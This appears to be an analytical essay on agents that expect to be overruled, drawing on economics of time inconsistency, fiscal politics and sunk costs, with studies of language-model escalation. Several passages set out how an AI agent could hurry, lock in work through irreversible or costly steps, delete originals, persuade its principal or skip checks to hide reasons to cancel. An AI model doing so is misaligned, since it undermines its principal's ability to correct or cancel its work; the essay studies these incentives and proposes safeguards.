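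Now suppose that no lawyer calls, but the owner spends an evening reading the old files and grows attached to them. Monday's instruction matched what the owner wanted at the time, so it wasn't a mistake. The owner valued the act at +10 on Monday but values it at −20 on Thursday, and someone has to decide which value the agent should use. The off-switch game doesn't settle this choice, because it assumes that U_a never changes and that the human only reveals it.

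Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem by giving a person a different reward function (a rule for scoring what the AI does) for each state of mind they might be in. The AI's actions can change that state of mind. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single course of action is best by all the reward functions the person might come to have.

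They compare eight standards that an AI could use, and find a flaw in each:

| Standard | Whose preferences count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person's at the start | Holds the person to wishes they may have outgrown |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Gives early objections to manipulation no weight |
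| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and still allows influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
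| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The fixed-goal agent comes close to using the initial standard. Carroll and colleagues say this can cause "reward lock-in", in which the AI entrenches the person's early preferences rather than the work itself. The deferring agent uses the final standard if it judges everything by what the owner wants in the end, and this gives it its own motive to interfere. If it could talk the owner out of their attachment to the old files, it could delete them for a sure 10 instead of waiting for an expected 6, so persuasion would be worth up to 4 to it. It has no such motive when the revision corrects a mistake, because talking the owner out of the lawyer's advice would not stop a court from asking for the originals.

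Carroll and colleagues give two examples that count against a formula for separating good influence from bad. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects beforehand but wants more once he believes them. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge a tired Diana off the couch. She objects beforehand but favours the nudges once she is exercising. The two cases are mathematically identical, including the payoffs. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, so any rule based only on the structure of the problem must get one of the cases wrong.

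An agent may be unable to tell a correction from a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual methods of learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. A revision may also be a passing fluctuation that the principal would reverse a week later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift between sessions, and argues that researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to learn whether and how their views change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments, and finds it unclear which of a person's layers of preference should have authority. It also notes that satisfied preferences alone do not show whether an AI respected a person's choices or shaped what they came to want.

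Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer, but observe that people manage without one when they help friends whose wishes change. Their most cautious standard would still let the archive agent do some work, because it allows any action that every version of the owner rates at least as highly as doing nothing. The agent could convert all the files, assuming that both Monday's owner and Thursday's would welcome that. It could not delete the originals, so an owner who never changed their mind would keep paying to store them.

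## People and governments that expect to be overruled

If the archive's owner grows attached to the old files between Monday and Thursday, the owner overrules their own instruction. Economists have studied such reversals since the 1950s. They usually treat the Monday owner and the Thursday owner as two decision-makers with different preferences, and the later one has the final say. An owner who expects the reversal on Monday is in much the same position as a fixed-goal agent. They want Monday's plan to go through but know that their Thursday self will cancel it.

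### Plans that a later self will not follow

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether people who make the best spending plan they can today will keep to it later if nothing unexpected happens. In general they won't, because they give less weight to things that are further off. Strotz's example is a person planning to drink champagne next 26 September. If they value it because that day is their birthday, they will value it just as much when September comes. But if they value it less now because it is months away, they will value it more as the date approaches, and may no longer think the old plan is best.

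*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of people reversing their preferences as time passes. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way.

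Strotz showed that people who weigh future dates by their distance avoid such reversals only if they discount at a constant rate. An agent that faces a constant revision hazard in effect discounts this way, so it may hurry but has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans as long as the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same. The agent that learns how often its principal changes their mind, and discounts by 1/(1 + kt), meets this condition because each step without a revision lowers its estimate of k by just enough to keep these relative weights the same. If it repeatedly went back to its first estimate, it would keep changing its plans.

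According to Strotz, people who know that they will abandon their plans can commit themselves in advance, so that the later self has no choice or is penalized for abandoning the plan. Or they can rule out every plan they won't follow and pick the best of the rest, which makes them *sophisticated* planners. *Naive* planners do neither, because they expect to stick to their plans. Strotz committed himself by choosing to receive his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he gave up interest he could have used.

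Strotz thought commitment should be more common than it is, and explained the shortfall by uncertainty. People don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities will turn up, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Even someone who distrusts their later self therefore has a reason to leave that self some freedom. This reason is close to the option value that makes a deferring agent wait.

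Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes an example by Peter Hammond (1976) in which naive and sophisticated planners choose differently. Someone is considering trying an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they have started, though, they will prefer to continue. The naive planner starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated planner foresees that they wouldn't stop, so they never start. Lotito adds a third type, the *resolute* chooser described by Edward McClennen, who starts and then stops as planned, even though by then they would rather continue.

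The sophisticated planner in this example responds to an expected revision by doing nothing instead of hurrying. If the first step gives a choice to someone who will misuse it, it may be best not to take that step. A minister who expects the next government to use a new database against its critics might decide not to build it. Resolute choosers can sometimes make themselves follow an earlier plan, but this solution isn't available to the minister because the next government would have to be the one to stick to the plan.

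### How foresight brings a choice forward

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) worked out how foresight affects timing. Suppose you have a coupon for one film, which you can use on any of the next four Saturdays. The cinema will show a mediocre film, then a good one, then a great one, and finally a Johnny Depp film, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. On any Saturday, you count that night's film at full value and all later films at half. Someone without this bias would wait for the Depp film.

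| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive planner sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated planner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The naive planner always believes they will see the Depp film if they wait. That film is worth half of 13, or 6.5, to them, which is more than the first two films but less than the third, so they go in week three.

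The sophisticated planner works backwards. In week three they would see the great film, because it is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5. In week two, waiting would therefore mean seeing the great film at half value, so they would see the good film, because 5 is more than 4. In week one, waiting therefore means seeing the good film at half value, which is 2.5. The mediocre film is worth 3, so they see it in week one.

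In week one, the sophisticated planner still values the Depp film at 6.5, more than twice as much as the film they go to see, and would gladly commit to waiting for it if they could. This is hurrying in the strict sense, because they act three weeks earlier than they would if their later selves had to follow the plan. The naive planner has the same tastes but sees a much better film.

In the hazard model, a revision leaves the agent with nothing. The film-goer will see a film whatever happens, but hurries because the next self would spend the coupon on one only slightly better. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with a smaller loss. An agent can take a payoff worth 8 now or start on a plan worth 9. It takes the 8 because, if it started the plan, its next self would prefer a quicker reward and change the plan to one that the first self values at only 5.

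In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, because the sophisticated planner expects less from waiting. Acting earlier is sometimes an improvement, as in another of their examples, where you must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The best choice is to write it in week one, when the film is mediocre. The naive planner keeps putting it off until week four and misses the best film. The sophisticated planner puts it off once, but writes it in week two because they see that a second delay would lead to week four.

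Their third example is closer to the choice between fast and careful work. Someone has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, when they have more time. The televised sport they would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A person without a bias towards the present would write on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. The sophisticated planner knows that on Saturday they would watch the game and leave the paper until Sunday, for a net gain of only 5. So they write a worse paper on Friday, for a net gain of 9. Giving up a third of the paper's value to avoid postponing it is the right choice, given what they would otherwise do.

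It is less clear how many people plan like this. O'Donoghue and Rabin see evidence of foresight in people's use of Christmas clubs to save for the holiday, since a naive planner would see no need for one. But people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lack today. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly foresighted and partly naive. The film-goer goes in week one only because they foresee giving in twice later, so many real film-goers would probably hold out longer.

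Someone who expects to be overruled may also prefer not to find things out. In *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025), a researcher decides what to test, and a decision-maker then acts on the results. If the researcher expects the decision-maker to overreact to the results, the researcher may run no tests. When only one quantity is unknown, the model implies that this happens once the decision-maker responds at least twice as strongly as the researcher would like, because such a response does the researcher no good and may do harm. Benkert and colleagues also apply the model to one person whose preferences may change between learning and deciding, and find that naivety can be an advantage.

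This suggests another reason why the archive agent might skip comparing the old and new files. If it thinks the owner would cancel the whole conversion over a few damaged files, it may skip the check so that nobody counts them. It would then do so even if the check took no time, because its purpose would be to keep the owner from learning of a reason to cancel.

### Governments that borrow before they lose office

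Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to share out the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. A brother who knows that his successor will not favour the same people can set up a trust for them that nobody can revoke, or be especially generous to them while he is still in charge.

A government that expects to lose an election faces the same choice, and it can conveniently be generous early by borrowing. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987; final version 1990) analyses two parties that want to spend public money on different things. An election at the start of each term decides which of them governs. The winner cannot bind the next government's taxes or spending, but the next government has to honour the winner's debts.

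Debt left to the next term raises taxes and reduces public spending in that term. The party in office suffers from the lower spending only if it wins again, because otherwise the money would have been spent on things it doesn't value. So the less likely it is to win, the more it borrows. In this model, a planner certain to stay in office would not borrow at all, whatever mix of spending they preferred.

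A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a government collects 100 in each of two terms, and values spending on its own programme by its logarithm, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the last. It stays in office for the second term with probability P, and otherwise its programme ends. If there is no interest, it will choose the amount of borrowing b that maximises

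log(100 + b) + P log(100 − b)

which gives b = 100(1 − P)/(1 + P). A government sure of re-election borrows nothing. With an even chance it borrows 33, and with a one in four chance it borrows 60, leaving only 40 to spend in the second term. The chance of losing office, 1 − P, plays the part of the revision hazard. The sum leaves out the effects of taxes, which Alesina and Tabellini include.

In their model, debt also grows with the distance between the parties. In the simplified version, a government with an even chance of re-election borrows 14 instead of 33 if it values its opponent's spending half as much as its own. A rule that every government must spend at least a minimum on each kind of public good also raises debt. Presumably the rule protects part of the outgoing party's programme, so the debt mostly cuts into the spending its opponent wants.

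*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) considers governments that disagree about how much to spend rather than what to spend money on. A conservative government wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want more. Spending ends up between the levels the two would choose if each were always in power. The conservative government borrows more than it would if it were staying in office, provided it is more "stubborn" than its successor in a sense the model defines.

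The condition matters because the conservative government also has a reason to borrow less. Its successor's spending will require high taxes later, and collecting some of the money now would spread the tax burden over time. A government that cares enough about keeping spending down will borrow anyway, to leave its successor short of money.

What a government should do when it expects to lose therefore depends on the type of disagreement. If the parties want to spend on different things, both have a reason to borrow. If they disagree about total spending, the party that wants more has a reason to leave its thrifty successor with less debt, since a government with money in hand finds it harder to justify cuts. This last point is an inference from Persson and Svensson's argument, but it suggests that an agent who expects to be overruled might sometimes hold resources back for the principal to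 use later.

Borrowing combines hurrying with lock-in. The outgoing government gets more of its programme done before the election, and its successor can do less afterwards. This works only because the successor has to repay the debt, and Alesina and Tabellini assume that every government repays. If a new government could refuse to repay its predecessor's debts, lenders would worry about the election too, and the outgoing government would find it harder to borrow. A government can also try to bind its successor by starting projects that are expensive to abandon.

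### Whose will should count

All these models predict what a decider will do if it expects to be overruled, but they don't address whether it should get its way. Economists like to say that consumers are the best judges of their own interests, but that doesn't settle whose judgment to follow when the consumer of today and the consumer of next year disagree. Strotz asked which of them should be sovereign if, say, the maker of an irrevocable trust later tries to revoke it, and he doubted that the question had an answer.

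Derek Parfit gave the problem its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

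Parfit suggests that if he does change his mind and asks her to release him, she may feel unable to. She made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man may seem to her to be someone else, with no power to release her from it. But he is her husband, it will be his land, and he may have learned something about estates or peasants since he was twenty-five.

His wife is an agent with two conflicting instructions from one principal. A fixed-goal agent would refuse him and a deferring agent would consent. Strotz's rule of thumb for such cases was to trust people's decisions about their own future unless they concern the next year or two. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly judge outcomes from a long-run point of view that gives no special weight to the present. Both approaches seem sensible for someone who wants to save money or finish a paper, where the later self is giving in to temptation.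 They are less helpful here because the older nobleman is acting on different ideals, not impatience, and nothing in the story shows that the earlier ideals were better.

The young man did ask to be bound, which favours the wife's refusal. He foresaw this very request and told her how to respond. The archive's owner did neither on Monday, so an agent that deletes files early to protect Monday's instruction would be imposing a commitment its principal never made, and it can't cite the nobleman's case in its defence.

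The nobleman also had to lock in his decision with a document because he did not yet own the land and so could not hurry the gift. If he had already owned it, he could have given it away that afternoon, and his older self would have had nothing to revoke.

### Landowners, outgoing officials and expiring budgets

There is some evidence that people hurry when they expect to lose permission to act, and the clearest case concerns a woodpecker. Most of the evidence comes from people protecting their own interests or pursuing their own policies, so it is better evidence about the incentive than about loyal agents.

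The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southeastern United States, and the Endangered Species Act protects both the bird and its habitat. Once woodpeckers settle on private land, the law can restrict or prohibit logging there. Until then the owner can cut the trees, and a forest with no old pines won't attract the birds. An owner with woodpeckers nearby therefore has a reason to harvest early.

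Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested this with data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners were more likely to harvest plots nearer to woodpeckers, and they cut the trees there at a younger age. The hazard model would predict both results, because nearby birds raise the chance of a restriction and owners accept less mature timber to avoid it. The cutting is also a form of interference, because it destroys the habitat that would have led to the restriction.

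Comparing plots can't completely settle the matter, because land near woodpeckers may differ from other land in ways the data don't record. If pines grow faster there, for example, owners would cut them younger anyway. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) avoids part of this problem by looking at when owners acted. It studies land near Tucson, Arizona, where the government was deciding which areas to protect for a small owl. Development sped up directly after events likely to alarm owners, and the paper's preferred estimate is that development happened about a year earlier overall. Permanent differences between pieces of land would not explain that timing, though other local events might.

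Officials in an outgoing US administration are closer to the archive agent than the landowners were. The landowners had no principal, but these officials act on behalf of the public, which has just chosen someone else. The rules they issue between the election and the inauguration are called midnight regulations. A new president can easily halt a rule that is still in draft, but an agency usually has to repeat the whole rulemaking process to repeal a finished one.

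Jay Cochran (2001), in *The Cinderella Constraint*, measured late-term rulemaking since the late 1940s by counting pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The journal had about 17 percent more pages in the final months of outgoing administrations than in the same months of non-election years. Page counts are a crude measure, because one long technical rule can fill more pages than a dozen important short ones, and the journal also prints notices that change nothing.

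Even a real surge would have several possible causes. Officials may be trying to finish before their successors can stop them. They may also be completing work they had put off, like the procrastinators in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, who would do the same before any deadline. Or they may have held back unpopular rules until voters could no longer punish them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, examined midnight rules in 2012 and concluded that most had been under consideration long before the election and that many were routine. This makes it unlikely that officials invented most of them at the last minute, but it doesn't show that they would have finished them at the same pace if the election had gone the other way. A better test would compare administrations that handed over to a friendly successor with those that handed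 over to an opponent. Officials would complete delayed work in both cases, but they would have much less reason to hurry if the successor was friendly.

Haste might also lower the quality of the rules. Patrick McLaughlin (2011) found in *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity* that the White House office that reviews draft rules spent less time on each one when agencies submitted more. Shorter reviews could let more mistakes through, but review time is only an indirect sign of quality.

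Counting midnight regulations only after the election may also miss some of the hurrying. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session by a simple majority, if the president agrees. In 2017, Congress canceled more than a dozen Obama administration rules this way. Officials who want a rule to survive therefore have to finish it months before the election. If they plan that far ahead, the rush will come in the spring or summer.

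The best evidence on the quality of hurried work comes from US federal purchasing, although in this case Congress hasn't changed its mind. Much of the money it gives to agencies expires on 30 September, and an agency loses whatever it hasn't committed by then. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of the year. They also found that major information technology projects begun in that last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating from the government than other projects had, depending on the estimation method.

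This is consistent with people accepting worse projects when they are about to lose their authority to spend, but the rush itself may not be the cause. In Liebman and Mahoney's explanation, agencies hold money back during the year in case of emergencies and, if none comes, spend what is left on projects they had ranked lower. A careful official with plenty of time might therefore have bought the same mediocre system. Overworked contracting staff or a tendency to leave difficult projects until last could also produce the same pattern.

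The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it can carry over some unused money for information technology into later years. Its spending on information technology rose only slightly at the end of the year, and Liebman and Mahoney found no sign of the drop in quality they saw elsewhere, though a single department has few large projects to judge by. Like other departments, it had a budget and had to plan for emergencies, but it did not have to spend the money by 30 September to keep it.

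## Making work costly to cancel or undo

An outgoing government that can't finish a railway before the election can still spend enough on the project that its successor would be foolish to abandon it. It can do this without deceiving anyone.

Suppose a project costs 10 in total. The principal wanted it at the start, but after a change of mind it is worth only 4 to them, so they would not start it now. Whether they should cancel depends on how much the agent has already spent, because they can't get that money back either way. Cancelling costs nothing more, or 2 if someone has to clean up the site.

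| Already spent | Cost to finish | Value of finishing | Value of cancelling | Value of cancelling with clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Once the agent has spent 6, finishing is at least as good as cancelling. If cancelling requires a clean-up that costs 2, the threshold falls to 4. In general, if a project costs C in total, is worth v after the revision and costs k to cancel, the principal should finish it once spending reaches C − v − k.

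The principal is right to finish the project, but still ends up 6 worse off than if it had never begun. This happens only when the money can't be recovered. If the agent had bought equipment that the principal could resell for half its price, cancelling would be the better choice at every stage, and even after the project was finished, reselling the equipment would bring in more than the project was worth.

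### Why a fixed-goal agent starts with the expensive steps

Suppose the project has ten steps that take a day each, and the agent can do them in any order and still finish in ten days. Two steps cost 3 each and the other eight cost 0.5 each. If the agent starts with the expensive steps, it has spent 6 by the end of the second day. If it leaves them until last, its spending doesn't pass 6 until the ninth day.

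With a revision hazard of 5 percent per day, the project has a 90 percent chance of completion if the expensive steps come first and a 63 percent chance if they come last (assuming the principal finishes whenever the two choices are equally good). So a fixed-goal agent starts with the expensive steps, although this saves no time. A deferring agent would rather leave them until last, because the principal then loses less money if they change their mind. But the order of work is only weak evidence of an agent's motives, because builders have to lay foundations before walls, and a sensible agent may start with the step most likely to fail.

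Lock-in also makes haste less necessary. The agent in the earlier example preferred the sloppy four-step plan to the careful ten-step one. If either plan could reach the threshold in two steps, then at the same hazard the careful plan would be worth 0.857 and the sloppy one 0.722, so the agent would choose the careful plan. The principal would then get good work that they no longer want.

An agent can also make work harder to cancel without spending much. It might sign a contract with an exit penalty, or switch off an old system before the new one is ready. If the archive agent deletes each folder's originals as it goes, an owner who cancels halfway is left with an archive in two formats. Deletion is also worse than spending in one respect, because a file with no other copy can't be recovered at any price.

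Another method is to make the steps depend on one another. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out how far damage spreads when one action in a plan fails. If the plan has n actions and the failure is equally likely to hit any of them, the agent must recheck an average of

1 + R/n

actions, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. For ten actions in a single chain, the average is 5.5. For five separate chains of two, it is 1.5. Tewari has accidents in mind, such as a cancelled flight, but a changed instruction should spread in much the same way. An agent could therefore make its work harder to revise by chaining together steps that could have stayed separate.

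### Remaining cost and the sunk-cost fallacy

The principal in this model considers only what it will cost to finish. Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy continues because of the money already spent, even when cancelling would be better. An agent may also be reluctant to leave its own work unfinished, whatever its principal wants. People call all three sunk-cost lock-in. AI agents sometimes give "it's nearly finished" as a reason for not stopping, and this could express any of the three.

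*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes how biologists untangled a similar confusion about animals. Robert Trivers had suggested that parents favour offspring in which they have already invested more. Dawkins and Carlisle replied that older offspring are worth favouring because they need less care from then on. In a later experiment, mother mice with eight pups defended them against an intruder more fiercely than mothers with four. But past effort made no difference, since mothers that had raised eight pups and lost four a few hours earlier fought no harder than mothers that had only ever raised four.

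People seem more willing to put money into a project when they have already spent money on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent 90 percent of its $10 million budget when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish. When other students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to start developing such a plane, with the same rival already on the market, only 10 of 60 said yes.

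The remaining cost was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. But some students may have assumed that a $1 million plane would be worse than a $10 million one. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked another group about starting a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This addresses the worry about quality, but the new plane would cost ten times as much to finish as the one in the first version, so neither comparison holds both quality and remaining cost fixed.

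Their theatre experiment is better controlled. They charged season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8 at random, so on the night of any play everyone faced the same choice whatever they had paid. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. But the evidence is thin, because each group had fewer than twenty people and there was no significant difference in the second half.

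Barry Staw (1976) found that business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than students whose investment had succeeded. If principals behave like this, an agent can lock in a project well before spending is high enough to make finishing it the rational choice.

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to do something similar. The executive wanted to start building new plants without the anti-nuclear movement noticing. By the time protesters challenged the licences, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sane would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational because past spending should not affect the decision. But the executive could have been right for another reason, since a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build. The plan could therefore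 work even if the public ignored past spending, and might work sooner if past spending swayed them.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is a doubtful example of the sunk cost fallacy, even though the fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy. According to an account quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the British government privately thought the project was a commercial disaster but could not pull out because of political and legal problems. It seems the government continued because cancelling was too difficult, rather than because it reasoned badly about money already spent.

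Past spending can also be useful evidence. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that taking it into account is often rational because of what it reveals, its effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. For example, a project that has used its whole budget and is still unfinished will probably need more than its original plan implied.

### Whether language models escalate

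Tests of language models give mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B under any condition, compared with a difference of about 35 percentage points in humans. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini, which had to split $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which it had already funded. It gave that division $14.41 million on average if the earlier investment had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. When a predecessor had made the failed investment, the model gave the division $5.18 million. The model therefore gave slightly less to a failing division when it was responsible for the earlier investment, the opposite of what Staw found.

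Barkett and colleagues got very different results when two copies of the model had to decide together. The copies backed the failing division in 99 percent of trials when they were equals, compared with 46 percent when one was in charge and the other advised. These figures are doubtful, however, because the paper reports that one division's average share was 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other but 0.49 overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size.

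In the last experiment, the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. But the vice president also had stock options tied to the division and feared losing their job, so the model may simply have played a self-interested character well.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) ran a test closer to agents' ordinary work. Their agents had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. Before each agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten unproductive search steps. Some agents got ten steps along a dead end, and others got ten irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next reached the productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant searches but only 23.5 percent after the dead end. The drop was 15 percentage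 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu told some agents that the earlier work was their own and others that another assistant had done it. This made no detectable difference, so the agents probably didn't stay on the wrong path to justify their own effort. They may just have been continuing a pattern in the text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports something similar in small models that use software tools. After a failed tool call was on record, the models' most likely next output was an exact repeat of that call in 19 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent before the attempt.

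*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models drop a goal they chose themselves. In one game, the player fills a net with a single kind of sea animal and loses the contents on switching to another kind. The animals on offer change, so switching is sometimes better. On a scale where 0 is ideal and higher numbers mean too much persistence, humans scored 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.5 and GPT-5 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to be scored, changing goals once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Nobody in the game told these 2025 models to stop, so the results don't show that they would refuse an order. An agent with this habit would persist even if its principal firmly promised not to revise its instructions, unlike an agent that is racing its principal.

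### Durable projects and early promises

Voters can also protect a choice by building something that lasts. Glazer (1989), in *Politics and the choice of durability*, shows that people who are unsure whether later voters will share their views tend to favour durable projects. Suppose a bridge is worth 5 per decade to its supporters. A cheap bridge costs 3 and lasts one decade, while a solid one costs 7 and lasts two. Two cheap bridges would cost only 6, but the next decade's voters may refuse to pay for the second. If they will agree with probability p, the cheap option has an expected net value of 2 + 2p, and the solid one has a net value of 3. Today's supporters should therefore choose the solid bridge whenever p is below one half.

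The solid bridge survives because only its upkeep still has to be paid for. Voters who would never have built it may still find it slightly useful, and they would have to pay to demolish it. A bus service lacks this protection because it needs new money every year. Voters can therefore use durability to limit later choices, roughly as the outgoing government used borrowing.

Lock-in can begin before anyone has built anything. *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the formal decision to build from the "real" one, which may come earlier, when the parties have in effect committed themselves. In the remaining-cost model, this early commitment is a large cost of cancelling. If the sponsor would lose 6 in credibility by backing out, the threshold is 10 − 4 − 6, or zero, and the sponsor will finish the project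 even if it has spent nothing. Two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed HSL-South, showed signs of lock-in both before and after the formal decision.

Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee (2022), in *Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects*, conclude that decision-makers misjudge the risk of lock-in and don't expect to regret it enough to avoid it. The transport blog Pedestrian Observations argues in *Early Commitment* (2021) that committing to a large project too soon leads to compromised designs and higher costs, and recommends keeping alternatives open for as long as possible. Costs may rise partly because a sponsor who can't withdraw has little bargaining power with contractors. None of this shows that officials lock projects in deliberately. Transport researchers use "lock-in" for any growing commitment to a poor course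 of action, planned or not.

### When early commitment helps the principal

Other people may need to know that a project will go ahead. A firm won't build a warehouse beside a planned railway if it thinks the government may cancel the line. Glazer and Proost (2008) show in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending* that a leader who values a project highly can prove it by committing to spend a minimum amount on it, even if a later cancellation would then waste money. Tewari makes the related point that as replanning becomes easier for AI agents, the remaining reason to keep an old plan is that other people or agents rely on it.

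Commitment can also protect a plan from passing doubts. IESE Insight summarises work by Shlomi Sher and colleagues suggesting that people often have incomplete preferences, and that sticking to a choice is a rational way to gain consistency and stability. An agent might argue that starting with the expensive steps protects its principal's plan in this way.

Whether lock-in helps the principal depends on how often their doubts pass. Suppose a project costs 10 and looks worth 15, but the principal then has second thoughts and it looks worth only 4. With probability r, this is a passing scare and the project is worth 15. Otherwise, it is worth 4. If the project is locked in, the principal gains 5 in the first case and loses 6 in the second, for an average of 11r − 6. If little has been spent and they can still cancel, they get roughly 0. Lock-in therefore helps them only if more than about 55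 percent of their second thoughts are passing scares.

Even then, a pause may be better. A principal who waits until the scare has passed or proved justified keeps the gain of 5 in the first case and avoids the loss of 6 in the second. With r at 80 percent, lock-in is worth 2.8 and the pause is worth 4, minus any loss from the delay. Lock-in is therefore better only if the delay loses more than 1.2, as it might when a permit is about to expire. In most other cases, an agent that worries about its principal's moods could propose a cooling-off period at the start and let the principal decide.

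### Keeping the choice open

The least burdensome protection is often to put reversible and inexpensive steps first. In the ten-day project, this gives the principal until the ninth day to change their mind, and it adds no days if the steps can go in any order. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the two expensive steps are impossible, leaving them until last puts eight days of work and 4 units of money at risk. A small trial of the risky part can reduce that loss, but it also takes time.

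When no ordering of the steps keeps the work reversible, a principal can release money in stages and review the project before each payment. In the example, a first payment of 5 would cover one expensive step and four cheap ones, and the principal would still be better off cancelling if the project had lost its appeal. If cancelling would also require 2 in clean-up costs, the first payment has to stay below 4. The limit should cover everything the principal would lose by stopping, not just spending, including clean-up costs, files the agent has deleted and exit penalties in contracts it has signed.

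Three one-day reviews turn a ten-day job into a thirteen-day one. If the chance of a revision is 5 percent per day, the chance of finishing without one falls from 60 to 51 percent, which gives a fixed-goal agent more reason to rush each stage or mislead the reviewer. Unspent money should carry over from one stage to the next, or the agent may hurry to spend it, as US agencies do in September when their fiscal year ends.

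A review helps only if the reviewer is willing to cancel. Staw's result suggests choosing someone who did not approve the project. Teaching reviewers about sunk costs may not be enough, since Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the sunk cost effect. People may also evade stricter procedures. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* mentions a bank that introduced rules to stop its loan officers from putting more money into bad loans. Some officers found ways around the rules, but the overall result still seems to have been an improvement.

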